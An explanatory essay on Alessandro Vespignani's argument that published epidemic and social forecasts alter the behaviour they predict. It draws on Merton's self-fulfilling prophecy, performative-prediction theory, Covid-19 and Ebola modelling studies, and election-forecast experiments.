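# Alessandro Vespignani on forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

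## What does Vespignani say happens when a forecast is made public?

Alessandro Vespignani is an Italian physicist who forecasts epidemics and directs the Network Science Institute at Northeastern University in Boston. Since 2009, he has argued that forecasting a society differs from forecasting the weather because people may change what they do when they hear the forecast. A published prediction can therefore help prevent or bring about the outcome it describes.

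According to Experience Magazine, Vespignani earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at the University of Rome in 1994, with a dissertation on fractals. From 2001 he published papers on how computer viruses spread through networks, and at Indiana University he turned to biological viruses. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, his team correctly predicted, months ahead, when infections would peak in 42 countries. He worked on Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and then on Zika, where US health officials used his projections to choose sites for vaccine trials. His lab's model simulates individual people, in principle the whole population of the world, and moves them using data on flights and daily travel. On 12 February 2020, when the United States had found 14 cases of Covid-19, the model showed the virus spreading across the world. His team ran more simulations for six days, and then he warned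 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The year before, Vespignani had published a book for general readers with the journalist Rosita Rijtano. The newitalianbooks catalogue entry, *L’algoritmo e l’oracolo* (2020), gives his goal as building tools to predict large pandemics, the spread of information on the web and the formation of consensus. According to the Italian subtitle, the book explains how science predicts the future and helps us change it. These two aims can conflict, because a prediction may not come true if people use it to change the future.

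### The argument of the 2009 essay

Vespignani had already written about this difficulty ten years earlier in *Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems* (2009), a short essay for the journal *Science*. He asks why meteorologists can project the path of a hurricane when nobody could do the same for the next pandemic. A techno-social system is his term for infrastructure, such as air travel or the internet, whose working depends on how people use it. Epidemics spread through such systems. The Black Death spread across fourteenth-century Europe roughly as ink spreads through water, whereas air passengers now carry viruses from place to place.

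Vespignani's first answer is that social forecasters know less about their subject than weather forecasters do. Weather models start from the physical laws that govern fluids and gases, and satellites photograph the turbulence itself, while social forecasters start from a patchy understanding of human behaviour. In 2009 nobody had worldwide figures on how people move, how a sense of risk grows in a population, or how readily people take up new habits.

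Vespignani is optimistic about filling that gap in much of the essay. Researchers had used websites that track banknotes to estimate how people travel, and had followed 100,000 people through their mobile phones for six months. Modellers could feed such data into simulations. Vespignani reproduces one that traces an imaginary pandemic from Hanoi through 3,200 populations around the world. Epidemic forecasting would gradually resemble meteorology if missing data were the only problem.

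Vespignani thinks forecasting behaviour in a crisis is a harder problem. In ordinary times, a techno-social system settles into a steady state. Commuters choose their roads by the traffic, the traffic depends on their choices, and the pattern stays much the same from week to week, so a forecaster can extrapolate from it. A pandemic or a major natural disaster drives behaviour out of this equilibrium and, in his words, "into unknown territory". Records of ordinary commuting are a poor guide to how people will travel when they fear infection.

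"Social behaviors react and adapt to knowledge of predictions," Vespignani writes, so the predictions become "part of the system dynamic", which does not happen in physical systems. This is separate from the problem that frightened people behave unusually in a crisis, which they would do even if no forecast were published. It is also harder to solve with better modelling, because even a perfect model of people who have not seen the forecast can be wrong about those who have. Vespignani says more accurate models may partly solve some related problems, including the ethical danger of imposing costly controls based on a mistaken forecast.

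He drew three research tasks from this. Scientists should gather large-scale data on how information spreads and how people react during crises, which he thought was already feasible using mobile phones, Twitter logs and other social tools. They should develop formal models that quantify how risk perception and awareness affect a system. They should also build monitoring systems that feed observations into the computer models in real time, so that forecasters can see behaviour changing and adjust.

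These tasks are sensible, but they are broader than the problem that prompted them. A phone record can show that someone stayed at home, but not whether they did so because they had read a forecast, had a sick neighbour or were obeying an order. Measuring the effect of publication would also require knowing who saw which forecast and when, which Vespignani does not list among the data to collect.

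### Umbrellas

Sixteen years later, he put the contrast with weather more simply. McCormick Hibbert (2025), in *COVID data revolutionized disease projection models. Northeastern researchers explain what’s next*, quotes him as saying, "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." But if everybody avoids certain places or washes their hands more often during an epidemic, it spreads differently.

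The comparison is good but limited, because weather forecasts change behaviour too. People carry umbrellas because of them and leave the coast before a hurricane, and Vespignani himself credits such forecasts with saving thousands of lives. People's reactions to a rainfall forecast cannot change how much rain falls, but a forecast of how many people the hurricane will kill may prove wrong because its readers evacuate. A single weather bulletin may contain both kinds of forecast.

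### Merton's two prophecies

The idea is older than Vespignani's essay. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton imagines a flourishing bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived for years.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and provokes new behaviour that makes the false belief come true. He adds that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right all along. Only in a footnote does he mention the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called self-defeating, which fails because it changes what people would otherwise have done.

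Slightly looser definitions work better for forecasts. Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, and publishing a self-defeating one makes it less likely. Merton's version requires a belief that starts out false, but many forecasts are neither true nor false when issued. Suppose an analyst gives a shaky bank a 20 per cent chance of failing, and the announcement scares off enough depositors to raise the chance to 50 per cent. The analyst made no error about the bank as it stood before the announcement, but the forecast was still self-fulfilling because publishing it made failure more likely.

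Merton's wording is very close to Vespignani's. Merton writes that predictions become "an integral part of the situation", and that this is peculiar to human affairs. Astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not disturb its orbit. Vespignani's 2009 essay does not cite Merton or use the terms "self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating", and it leaves open whether the public's reaction will make a forecast more or less likely to come true. Writers often arrive at this idea independently, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists several later rediscoveries and renamings, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". Vespignani adds to the idea by placing the problem within computational forecasting, where a modeller might hope to measure the reaction and write an equation for it.

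### Reacting to a disease, reacting to a forecast

People tend to stay at home when they see their neighbours fall ill. They may also stay at home after reading a forecast that the hospitals will be full in three weeks, even if nobody they know is ill. Discussions of epidemic forecasting often fail to distinguish these two reactions, which can look identical on a graph of daily contacts.

Vespignani's examples in the Northeastern University article are mostly of people reacting to the disease. He says you become more careful as infections rise and "you or your friends start to get sick". He also mentions people who changed their habits when they heard news of the pandemic, before any government order. News is a mixed case, because a report of overcrowded wards abroad describes the present there and suggests what may happen here. The article describes his 2025 study of behavioural models,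 which concerns how transmission and behaviour affect each other. His 2009 argument depends on behaviour changing an epidemic and on a published forecast changing behaviour, and the umbrella comparison therefore establishes only that the first can happen.

A modeller can represent caution in the face of illness with a rule that reduces contacts as cases or deaths rise, then run the model and publish the result. That rule doesn't account for people's responses to the forecast itself. If people also respond to the forecast, the model needs its own output as an input, because the published number affects their contacts, which in turn affect the outcome being predicted. Record and Pershing's *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (2020) deals with this feedback, in which a forecast of a high peak can prompt quarantine or social distancing, which may then lower the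 peak.

Some evidence that people respond to forecasts comes from Vespignani's own work. Experience Magazine reports that one night in mid-to-late February 2020, he told his colleague David Lazer that the numbers in New York would soon get very bad and that things would shut down. Lazer stocked up on frozen food, pasta sauce and toilet paper. In early March, Joe Curtatone, the mayor of Somerville, Massachusetts, attended a meeting about the lab's modelling and then arranged for other local leaders to hear it. The mayors signed a letter urging the governor to close every school in the state, and he did so three days later. Curtatone said, "Without that help, that guidance, we would have acted later."

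His account is the best direct example in Vespignani's record of a reaction to a forecast, but nobody can say how long the governor would have waited without the letter, since news of the pandemic was worsening everywhere that month. The mayors also heard the forecast in a meeting, and Curtatone recalled that it went well beyond what the media were describing. The episode therefore shows officials acting on a briefing, but it is little evidence of how the public reacts to a published forecast.

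Vespignani evidently expected people to respond to how a forecast is presented as well as to its figures. As the epidemic grew, he told his team to stop drawing the bars on their charts in red because the charts had become "too terrifying", and they switched to blue. The figures stayed the same, so the new colour could matter only by changing how people responded to the charts.

Forecasts can also fail to change behaviour. In March 2025 Vespignani complained to an Italian parliamentary commission of inquiry into the handling of Covid-19 that when modellers described the situation, officials often answered that they could not see it yet and would wait three days (Senato della Repubblica, *Audizione di Alessandro Vespignani*, 2025). Cases were doubling every three days, so each wait doubled the problem. He roughly estimated that governments ended up facing an epidemic 16 times, in some cases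 30 times, larger than the one they could have confronted a couple of weeks earlier. He thought officials waited partly because a pandemic forecast, unlike a hurricane forecast, does not come with a satellite photograph.

Those officials were waiting to react to the disease, whereas Massachusetts mayors had acted on the forecast. *I piani del nemico* (2022), Vespignani's later book on forecasting in times of crisis, opens with a fictional example of a similar delay. In the diary of an invented influenza pandemic that begins in Siberia, the modellers put the true number of cases at up to ten times the official 200, and two days later the Kremlin repeats that schools and airports will stay open. People can respond to a forecast once it is published, but whether they do depends on whether they believe it. That uncertainty is one reason why scenarios, which state what would happen under given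 assumptions, have to specify how people are assumed to behave, as Vespignani notes in *Analisi e intelligence epidemiologica nelle prime fasi della pandemia*, the slides for his testimony.

### Can most behaviour be predictable if people react to predictions?

Vespignani has also made a much bolder claim about prediction. *The Oracle and the Algorithm*, an English proposal that predates the 2019 book and names Rosita Copioli as co-author instead of Rijtano, says that 90 per cent of what people do is "easily foreseeable". The claim is about people in the aggregate, and the proposal gives no source for it. None of the seven planned chapters is about the public's reaction to a forecast, though one deals with the failures of Google Flu Trends, which predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as US health authorities estimated.

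The 90 per cent figure is compatible with the feedback argument if it describes ordinary life. According to the 2009 essay, forecasters can extrapolate from steady habits, and the trouble begins in a crisis. The proposal's Zika example is one of the easier cases. A first simulation predicted that 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus. Vespignani then realised that people in city-centre flats, or in houses with fly screens, were less exposed than people in poor suburbs, and adding these conditions brought the estimates down to a realistic level. Living conditions are easier to forecast from because few families move to a better neighbourhood within a season in response to a forecast.

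The remaining tenth can still make a forecast badly wrong, because each generation of infections produces the next and the error compounds. Vespignani told the Senato della Repubblica inquiry that masks only 10 per cent effective would, across a population, reduce the number of people each case infects by 10 per cent. If a forecaster misses a change of that size, infections multiply in each generation by only 0.9 times the factor the model assumes. After ten generations, new infections are about 35 per cent of the forecast, so the forecast is nearly three times too high. The missed behaviour probably isn't spread evenly over time, either. If it clusters in emergencies, a high average score hides failures in the weeks when people most want a forecast.

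With that qualification, the percentage can stand. The proposal's grander hope, of "a future without secrets, a future we can control", is much harder to reconcile with the essay, at least if everyone can read the predictions. The second of the three research tasks offers a partial way out, because reactions to a forecast may be regular enough for the forecaster to model and allow for. Another way out is to keep the forecast private, so that the public cannot adapt to it. The forecaster can then use it to steer people who do not know it exists. Vespignani and Copioli warn of something very close to this in the proposal, where they fear algorithms that can "define" the future as well as predict it. Their examples are Cambridge Analytica, which profiled voters through their Facebook accounts to send them targeted political messages, and a system from the Chinese search company Baidu that predicts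 where crowds will form, which the authorities could use against protests.

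## How can a forecast undo its own outcome or bring it about?

Suppose a health agency announces that a city's hospitals will be full in three weeks. Residents who believe it think they are in more danger than before, so they cancel dinners and work from home. The virus then spreads less, fewer people fall ill than the agency predicted, and the forecast turns out wrong because people acted on it. This may not happen if residents miss the announcement, doubt it, or believe it but still have to go to work.

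This feedback may also continue after the outlook improves. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing describe how a milder forecast encourages people to ease their precautions, which can push infections up again. An agency that publishes a reassuring update may therefore contribute to a rebound.

### An invented epidemic

Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose 10,000 people in a town would catch a disease this winter if nobody published a forecast, and that every two cases announced frighten people into preventing one. If the agency announces F cases, the number who actually fall ill is

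10,000 − 0.5F

If the agency announces 10,000 cases, 5,000 people fall ill. The forecast would have been exactly right if the agency hadn't published it. For a published forecast to be right, the announced number, F, must equal the number of people who fall ill after hearing it. Solving F = 10,000 − 0.5F gives 6,667, so if the agency announces 6,667 cases, that many people fall ill. This is a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after people have reacted to it.

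It also leaves 1,667 more people ill than the announcement of 10,000, which was twice the true figure. The most accurate forecast is therefore not the one that leaves the fewest people ill, so choosing which number to announce is partly an ethical decision.

An agency that didn't know how strongly people react might look for the right number by trial and error, each winter announcing the previous winter's total. The table shows what would happen if every winter started from the same conditions and the agency first announced 6,000. Each later figure is both one winter's outcome and the next winter's announcement.

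| Cases prevented per case announced | Winter 1 | Winter 2 | Winter 3 | Winter 4 | Winter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 6,500 | 6,750 | 6,625 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 1.2 | 6,000 | 2,800 | 6,640 | 2,032 | 7,562 |

When people prevent half a case for each case announced, the gap between the agency's forecast and 6,667 halves every winter. When they prevent one case for each case announced, the forecast keeps alternating between 6,000 and 4,000, although a forecast of 5,000 would have been correct immediately. When they prevent 1.2 cases for each one announced, the swings grow until the agency announces no cases one year and 10,000 the next. A self-consistent forecast still exists, at about 4,545, but the agency never reaches it by announcing last winter's outcome. A more cautious agency could announce the average of last winter's forecast and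 outcome. Its forecasts would run 6,000, 4,400, 4,560 and 4,544, ending within two cases of the self-consistent forecast.

In a real outbreak, each weekly forecast starts from a different number of infected and immune people, and readers who have seen two forecasts miss may pay less attention to the third.

Record and Pershing added the loop to a standard epidemic model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. The simulated people reduce their contacts in response to either current infections or the forecast peak. When they reacted fast enough, the peak fell by about 8 per cent if they responded to current infections and by about 12 per cent if they responded to the forecast. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since a forecast peak alarms people from the first day, when hardly anyone is ill.

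The 12 per cent reduction corresponds to a self-consistent forecast. With the note's parameters, its formula for the peak gives 67 per cent of the population infected at once if nobody reacts. If contacts respond to the forecast and the forecast responds to contacts, the peak settles at about 59 per cent, which is 12 per cent lower. However, the modellers wrote the reaction into the equations, so the exercise can show what follows from a given reaction but not how strongly real people react.

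### Merton's bank, with numbers

The bank in Merton's essay shows the opposite effect, in which a forecast brings about its own outcome. Suppose the bank survives if fewer than 30 per cent of its depositors withdraw their money. If a published forecast of failure leads 60 per cent to withdraw, the bank fails. If only 5 per cent withdraw after a forecast of survival, it survives.

Whichever forecast the analyst makes comes true, so a perfect record would not show that the analyst knew anything about the bank's accounts. The town's health agency would have had trouble finding its one accurate number, whereas the analyst can choose between two accurate forecasts. That choice decides whether the depositors lose their savings.

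In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) explains why some forecasts defeat themselves and others fulfil themselves by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who expect everyone else to take the motorway avoid it, so a forecast of a jam can clear the road. Depositors who expect others to run on the bank withdraw their own money too, so a forecast of a run can cause one. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast can be possible even where a correct private one is not.

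During an epidemic, a forecast can prevent some of the outcomes it predicts and bring about others. People who expect crowded places to be full of infection avoid them, while people who expect others to hoard food start hoarding too. An announcement that a city is about to shut down could therefore lead to fewer infections than people expected and also cause the food shortages they feared.

### When can a public forecast be right?

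The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with authority would disturb the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public prediction can in principle still come true, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

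R(F) is the outcome that follows when someone announces the forecast F, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A forecast is self-consistent if R(F) = F. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so a graph of R against F starts on or above the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal, and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point will be correct. The proof assumes only that the outcome is bounded and that small changes in the forecast produce small changes in the outcome.

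The second condition is a stronger assumption than it looks, because governments often act on thresholds. Suppose the town closes its schools whenever the agency announces more than 6,000 cases, and that 3,000 people fall ill if the schools close and 10,000 if they stay open. Any announcement up to 6,000 is followed by 10,000 cases and any higher one by 3,000, so no announced number can be correct.

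Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can in a sense get round even this if they are allowed to randomise. The town's agency could announce 6,000 with probability three in seven and 6,001 otherwise. Over many winters the average outcome would be 6,000, almost exactly the average forecast, although every forecast would miss by at least 3,000. Perdomo similarly concludes that forecasts can pass demanding tests of calibration (agreement with outcomes on average) and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

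His paper belongs to a branch of machine learning called "performative prediction", which he and colleagues founded in 2020. In this work, a trained model takes the place of the announced number, and releasing the model changes the data it will be used on. A model is stable if no alternative would do better on the data its release produced, though a different model might have produced data that were easier to predict. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model when, among other conditions, the reaction to each release is weak enough, much as the agency's announcements settled in the first row of the table.

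Palacio-Vera points out that even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster must know the whole of R to find it, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Suppose the town's agency announces 6,667 cases because it expects people to prevent half a case for each one announced. If they prevent only a fifth of a case, 8,667 people fall ill. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of market exchange under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

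So public forecasts can succeed, contrary to the old claim, but the theorem is little help to a forecaster. In practice, forecasters need to know how strongly people will react, and they can learn that only from evidence.

### What the Covid-19 models measured

Vespignani's most direct work on this question is *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025). The paper tests three ways of including changing behaviour in an epidemic model, using data from the first wave of Covid-19 in eight cities and the South African province of Gauteng. The models describe the disease in the same way but differ in what makes people reduce their contacts.

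The data-driven model uses Google's reports on people's movements. If mobility falls by 30 per cent, the model reduces contacts to 49 per cent of normal (0.7 squared), on the reasoning that two people can meet only if both are out. The compartmental model uses no movement data. It moves people into a cautious group as the previous day's reported deaths rise, and gradually moves them back out. The effective-force model has no cautious group and lowers everyone's chance of infection using a formula based on recent and cumulative deaths.

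Gozzi and colleagues first fitted each model to weekly deaths after the event. The table gives the average error as a fraction of average weekly deaths, so 0.10 means the model was typically off by a tenth of that average.

| Place | Data-driven | Compartmental | Effective-force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Chicago | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gauteng | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Jakarta | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
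| London | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Madrid | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| New York | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Santiago de Chile | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The compartmental model performed best in seven places, though only narrowly in New York. This lead is less secure than it seems because the model has more adjustable parameters than the data-driven model. When Gozzi and colleagues used a measure that penalises extra parameters, the data-driven model was most likely to be the best choice in five places and the compartmental model in four.

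Each week they then fitted the models to the deaths so far, predicted the next four weeks, and compared the predictions with a baseline that repeats the last observed figure. On a score where 1 equals the baseline and lower is better, the compartmental model had a median of 0.64, the data-driven model 0.67 and the effective-force model 0.83. Nearly 70 per cent of the compartmental model's forecasts beat the baseline, compared with 60 and 58 per cent for the other two.

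The result is still striking, because the compartmental model uses no mobility data. One likely reason for it is that the data-driven model has to assume, when it forecasts, that mobility will stay at its last observed level, while the compartmental model lets people's caution grow and fade during the four weeks.

None of this isolates the effect of a forecast, because the models respond to deaths or to movement and none of them includes a published prediction. They also don't separate people who chose to stay at home from people whom a government ordered to. So the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the voluntary caution that Vespignani described to Northeastern University, which preceded any mandate.

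A good fit doesn't prove that a model's behavioural rule is right. For Santiago, the data-driven model estimated that each infected person would have infected 4.2 others in a population with no immunity or precautions, while the other two models' estimates were below 2. All three roughly reproduced the curve of deaths, but they differed in how much of it they attributed to the virus rather than to people's behaviour.

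The study's closest examples of people acting on a warning are Bogotá and Gauteng. Mobility fell there in early 2020, before the local epidemic had grown, and as a result the data-driven model wrongly placed the turning point in March or April. Behavioural rules based on local deaths would not capture such early caution. But Gozzi and colleagues attribute the fall to emergency measures adopted around the world, so it is better evidence of how governments acted than of how people respond to forecasts.

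Other work on behaviour in the pandemic has the same gap. In *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025) fitted models to deaths in 30 American locations. They argue that ignoring people's reactions distorts estimates of how transmissible a virus is and how many people it will finally infect. In their models, too, people react to deaths.

In a suggestive case that Record and Pershing mention, Britain and the United States took major national action only after Imperial College London published projections of millions of deaths if people kept mixing as usual. Signs of the epidemic were also widespread by then, so nobody can say how much the projections contributed.

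Direct evidence on whether telling people about a risk changes what they do is mixed. *Individual feedback on risk for acquiring SARS-CoV-2 infection* describes a Japanese study that gave people personal assessments of their risk. Preventive behaviour increased among those who received them between July and October 2021, but decreased in the groups studied early that year and the following winter. A personal risk score is not a forecast of an epidemic, but the result is relevant because a self-defeating forecast depends on people taking more care when they learn of a danger.

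### Elections

Election researchers have come closer to measuring the effect of publication, because they can show a forecast to some people and withhold it from others. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied forecasts that give a candidate's probability of winning. They first showed 4,151 Americans an invented Senate race. People who read that their candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected 56.5 per cent. Those who read the same forecast expressed as an 87 per cent chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent of the vote, mistaking a probable narrow win for a landslide.

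About 93 per cent said they would vote whichever version they saw, but stating an intention takes no effort, so the researchers had 1,171 other people play a game over five rounds. Players started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw forecasts of both the vote share and the probability of winning. A probability 20 points above even odds reduced voting by 3.4 per cent, and one 40 points above reduced it by 6.9 per cent. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

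A forecast that lowers turnout can defeat itself only if the leader's supporters stay at home at a higher rate than the other side's. If both sides stay at home equally, the leader still wins. In the game, whether a player's team was ahead or behind made no detectable difference to the effect on turnout, but Westwood and colleagues argue that the effect can be uneven in real elections. Websites with left-leaning audiences published most of the probability forecasts in 2016, so the forecasts may have discouraged Hillary Clinton's supporters more than Donald Trump's. With margins below 1 per cent in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, a small imbalance could have mattered. That remains a conjecture, and a game played for a dollar leaves out party loyalty and civic duty, which bring many people to the polls whatever the odds.

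Two cases outside the laboratory suggest that predicting a result can change real behaviour. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls leave little doubt about the result, so ordinary forecasts would presumably have a smaller effect. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House. Odds on a betting market followed, and yields on government bonds rose slightly. Because the forecast was wrong, this is unusually good evidence that traders were reacting to it, although some may have misread the same early counts themselves.

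*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes how a published probability could also fulfil itself, as donors move their money and journalists change their coverage to suit the apparent winner. According to the paper, the probability would instead undermine itself if the favourite's supporters thought the result was settled, or if the other side became alarmed and mobilised. The paper treats the size of any such effect as an open question.

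A more recent experiment used a real election forecast. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, surveyed 2,934 French voters just before the 2022 presidential election and showed some of them *The Economist*'s forecast in one or more formats. Seeing only the projected vote shares lowered people's expectations of Emmanuel Macron's share by nearly 5 points, while seeing only his probability of reaching the second round raised them by about as much. Seeing both left them roughly unchanged.

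Barnfield and colleagues measured whether a published forecast changed people's beliefs, but not whether anyone voted differently. Even to predict the change in beliefs, a forecaster would need to know how the forecast was presented as well as the number. In France, the same forecast shifted beliefs in opposite directions depending on how people saw it. Vespignani's team changed its chart bars from red to blue on a hunch that presentation affects how people react.

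## How can anyone tell whether such a forecast was right?

Comparing a forecast with what happened isn't enough to judge it if publishing it can change what happens. The town's announcement of 10,000 cases was wrong only because people heard it, and the forecast of a bank run came true for the same reason. Vespignani first asks whether the statement was a forecast at all. He explained this to the Italian parliamentary inquiry on Covid-19 on 25 March 2025, according to the uncorrected transcript (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico n. 27*, 2025).

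### Forecasts and scenarios

In a short-term forecast, the forecaster states what they expect, given present information. In the slides for his testimony, Vespignani limits such forecasts to between one and four weeks, and says that they get steadily worse over that time and must be constantly revised. A scenario depends instead on assumptions about people's behaviour, government measures and events abroad. Scenarios, he writes, "are not forecasts!!!" He told the inquiry that a government asking for scenarios wants to know roughly what will happen if it does one thing or another.

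The four-week limit is partly due to the way uncertainty about the growth rate compounds. Vespignani's team estimated early in 2020 that infections were doubling every 4.2 days, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 4.7. After one week of unchecked growth, the fast end of that range gives 1.3 times as many infections as the slow end. After four weeks it gives 2.7 times as many, and after twelve weeks 19 times as many. A long-range forecast would therefore be very uncertain even if nobody reacted to it.

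A short horizon also leaves less time for the forecast to affect its own outcome. Most of next week's hospital patients have already caught the virus, so a forecast published today can have little effect on their number, but it can change admissions in the fourth week considerably. The first week's score therefore mainly reflects what the forecaster knew about the epidemic, while the fourth week's also depends on how people responded to the forecast.

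Scenarios need a different test, because their assumptions never exactly match what happens. In his slides, Vespignani asks only that a set of scenarios should "contain" the possible outcomes, from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. That test alone is too easy to pass. If a modeller publishes one scenario with a thousand deaths and another with a million, the true number will almost certainly fall between them, but the government will have learned very little. The set is useful only if it is also narrow enough to help someone choose between policies.

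### The worst case

Vespignani told the inquiry that modellers have a contractual duty to include the worst case. The worst case shows whether a virus could be destructive and gives governments a benchmark against which to compare other courses of action. He said it is also the one scenario that will essentially never happen, yet people argue about it every time. He called this one of the great communication errors of the pandemic.

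He had been less keen on the exercise in August 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In an interview with Thomas in *Ebola Forecast*, he called worst-case scenarios "very speculative" and said he disliked making them or best-case ones, for fear of being too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Measuring a policy against an exaggerated worst case makes the policy look more effective than it was, a problem he did not raise at the hearing. Suppose modellers put the worst case at 100,000 deaths, the government imposes restrictions, and 20,000 people die. The restrictions appear to have saved 80,000 lives. If 50,000 people would have died without them, the true number saved was 30,000. The exaggeration can go unnoticed because nobody observes the epidemic without restrictions.

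### Combining models

Vespignani explained uncertainty to the commissioners with a map of US hurricane forecasts, on which each line is one model's predicted track. The lines diverge because the modellers handle the data and the equations differently. An ensemble combines such results into one forecast with a range of uncertainty. During the pandemic, his group and others displayed their separate forecasts, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the combined one.

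The range of a combined forecast depends on how the models are combined. Suppose three models predict next week's hospital admissions, and each gives a range that should contain the true number nine times out of ten. The ranges are 800 to 1,200, 1,000 to 1,400, and 2,000 to 2,600. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 1,267 to 1,733. That range lies mostly where none of the models puts much probability, and it hides how much they disagree. The alternative is to treat each model as equally likely to be right and pool their probabilities. If each model's probabilities follow a bell curve, the pooled range is about 870 to 2,490, which is much wider, as it should be when the models disagree this much.

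Over many weeks, anyone can check whether nine in ten outcomes fall inside the range. Ensembles have done well on real data. In testimony recorded in the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 22* (2025), Antonello Maruotti, a statistician at LUMSA University in Rome, described a European project that combined 32 models, including his own. He said the combination worked better than any single model.

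Combining models helps less when they all make the same mistake. If every model leaves out people's growing caution, all the forecasts may be too high, and their close agreement will make the ensemble look more certain than it should.

### Ebola in 2014

Thomas interviewed Vespignani during the Ebola epidemic, when the death toll had just passed 1,000. Vespignani said that modellers should redo any projection every two weeks, because people were becoming more aware of the disease and hospitals were improving their procedures. He put the chance of an outbreak in Western countries over the next two to three weeks at between 1 and 5 per cent. No outbreak occurred in that time, but a single result could not show whether his estimate was right. Testing it would take many similar forecasts, with outbreaks expected in 1 to 5 per cent of cases.

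By 27 October, officials had reported 13,703 infections, according to *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, and the true number was probably much higher. A week later, the journalist Declan Butler wrote in *Nature* that "on-the-ground data contradict the projections of published models", and listed several that had failed. About half of the epidemic's eventual reported cases had been recorded by then. By November 2015 the total had passed 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths, according to *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*.

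Caitlin Rivers and 23 co-authors replied in *Nature* that Butler had misunderstood what epidemic models are for. The Santa Fe Institute's *Op-ed* (2014), headlined "Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work", summarises their argument that projections encourage health agencies to intervene, and that the interventions change the course of the epidemic. In the letter, *Ebola* (2014), Rivers and her co-authors argue that case counts below the modelled baseline were an early sign that the response was having an effect.

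The Santa Fe Institute names only Rivers and its own fellow Sam Scarpino as signatories of the letter. Vespignani wrote a paper on the outbreak with both of them (Lofgren, Halloran and colleagues, 2015), but that does not make the letter a statement of his views.

Rivers's argument works only if the baseline was right. If a model predicts 10,000 cases and 4,000 occur, we can't tell from the case count whether the response prevented the other 6,000 or the model was wrong.

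Vespignani later took part in a review that pointed to both explanations. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, report that most models overestimated the epidemic's peak and final size. They attribute this partly to the models leaving out changes in people's behaviour and partly to their ignoring the way Ebola spreads in clusters. Ignoring the clustering was an ordinary modelling error, which would have made the projections too high even if they had not influenced anyone's behaviour.

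A change in behaviour also doesn't show that a forecast caused it. Another letter in the dispute, reprinted in the Ebola Communication Network's *The Power of Behavior Change*, attributes a decline in infections around Foya in Liberia to a local campaign that persuaded people to change their funeral practices and other habits. Those people may never have heard of a projection. The forecasts could still have helped if they brought money or staff to such campaigns.

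### Could such a forecast ever fail?

An obvious objection to Rivers's reply is that it counts a forecast as a success whatever happens. If cases soar, the modellers were right, and if cases stay low, their warning worked. We would then learn nothing from the forecast, and modellers would have no reason to improve.

The Bruno Kessler Foundation, a public research institute in Trento that presented its work to the Italian government's scientific committee, came close to inviting this objection. When critics said its forecasts had been wrong, it replied in a document of December 2021 that it had never made any. It considered Covid-19 unpredictable beyond two or three weeks, and said it had offered only scenarios and projections. It used "projections" to mean scenarios in which the situation stays as it is.

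The foundation had modelled several ways of ending Italy's first lockdown in May 2020. In the most notorious scenario, a complete reopening produced 150,000 patients who needed intensive care. The government reopened gradually, so the foundation argues that nobody can prove this scenario right or wrong. Critics called the number impossible. The foundation replies that about 40 per cent of critical patients were dying at the time, which would have meant 60,000 deaths, and that the autumn wave killed more people than that despite severe restrictions. This is a fair reply to the claim that the number was impossible, but a later wave can't show what a full reopening in May would have done.

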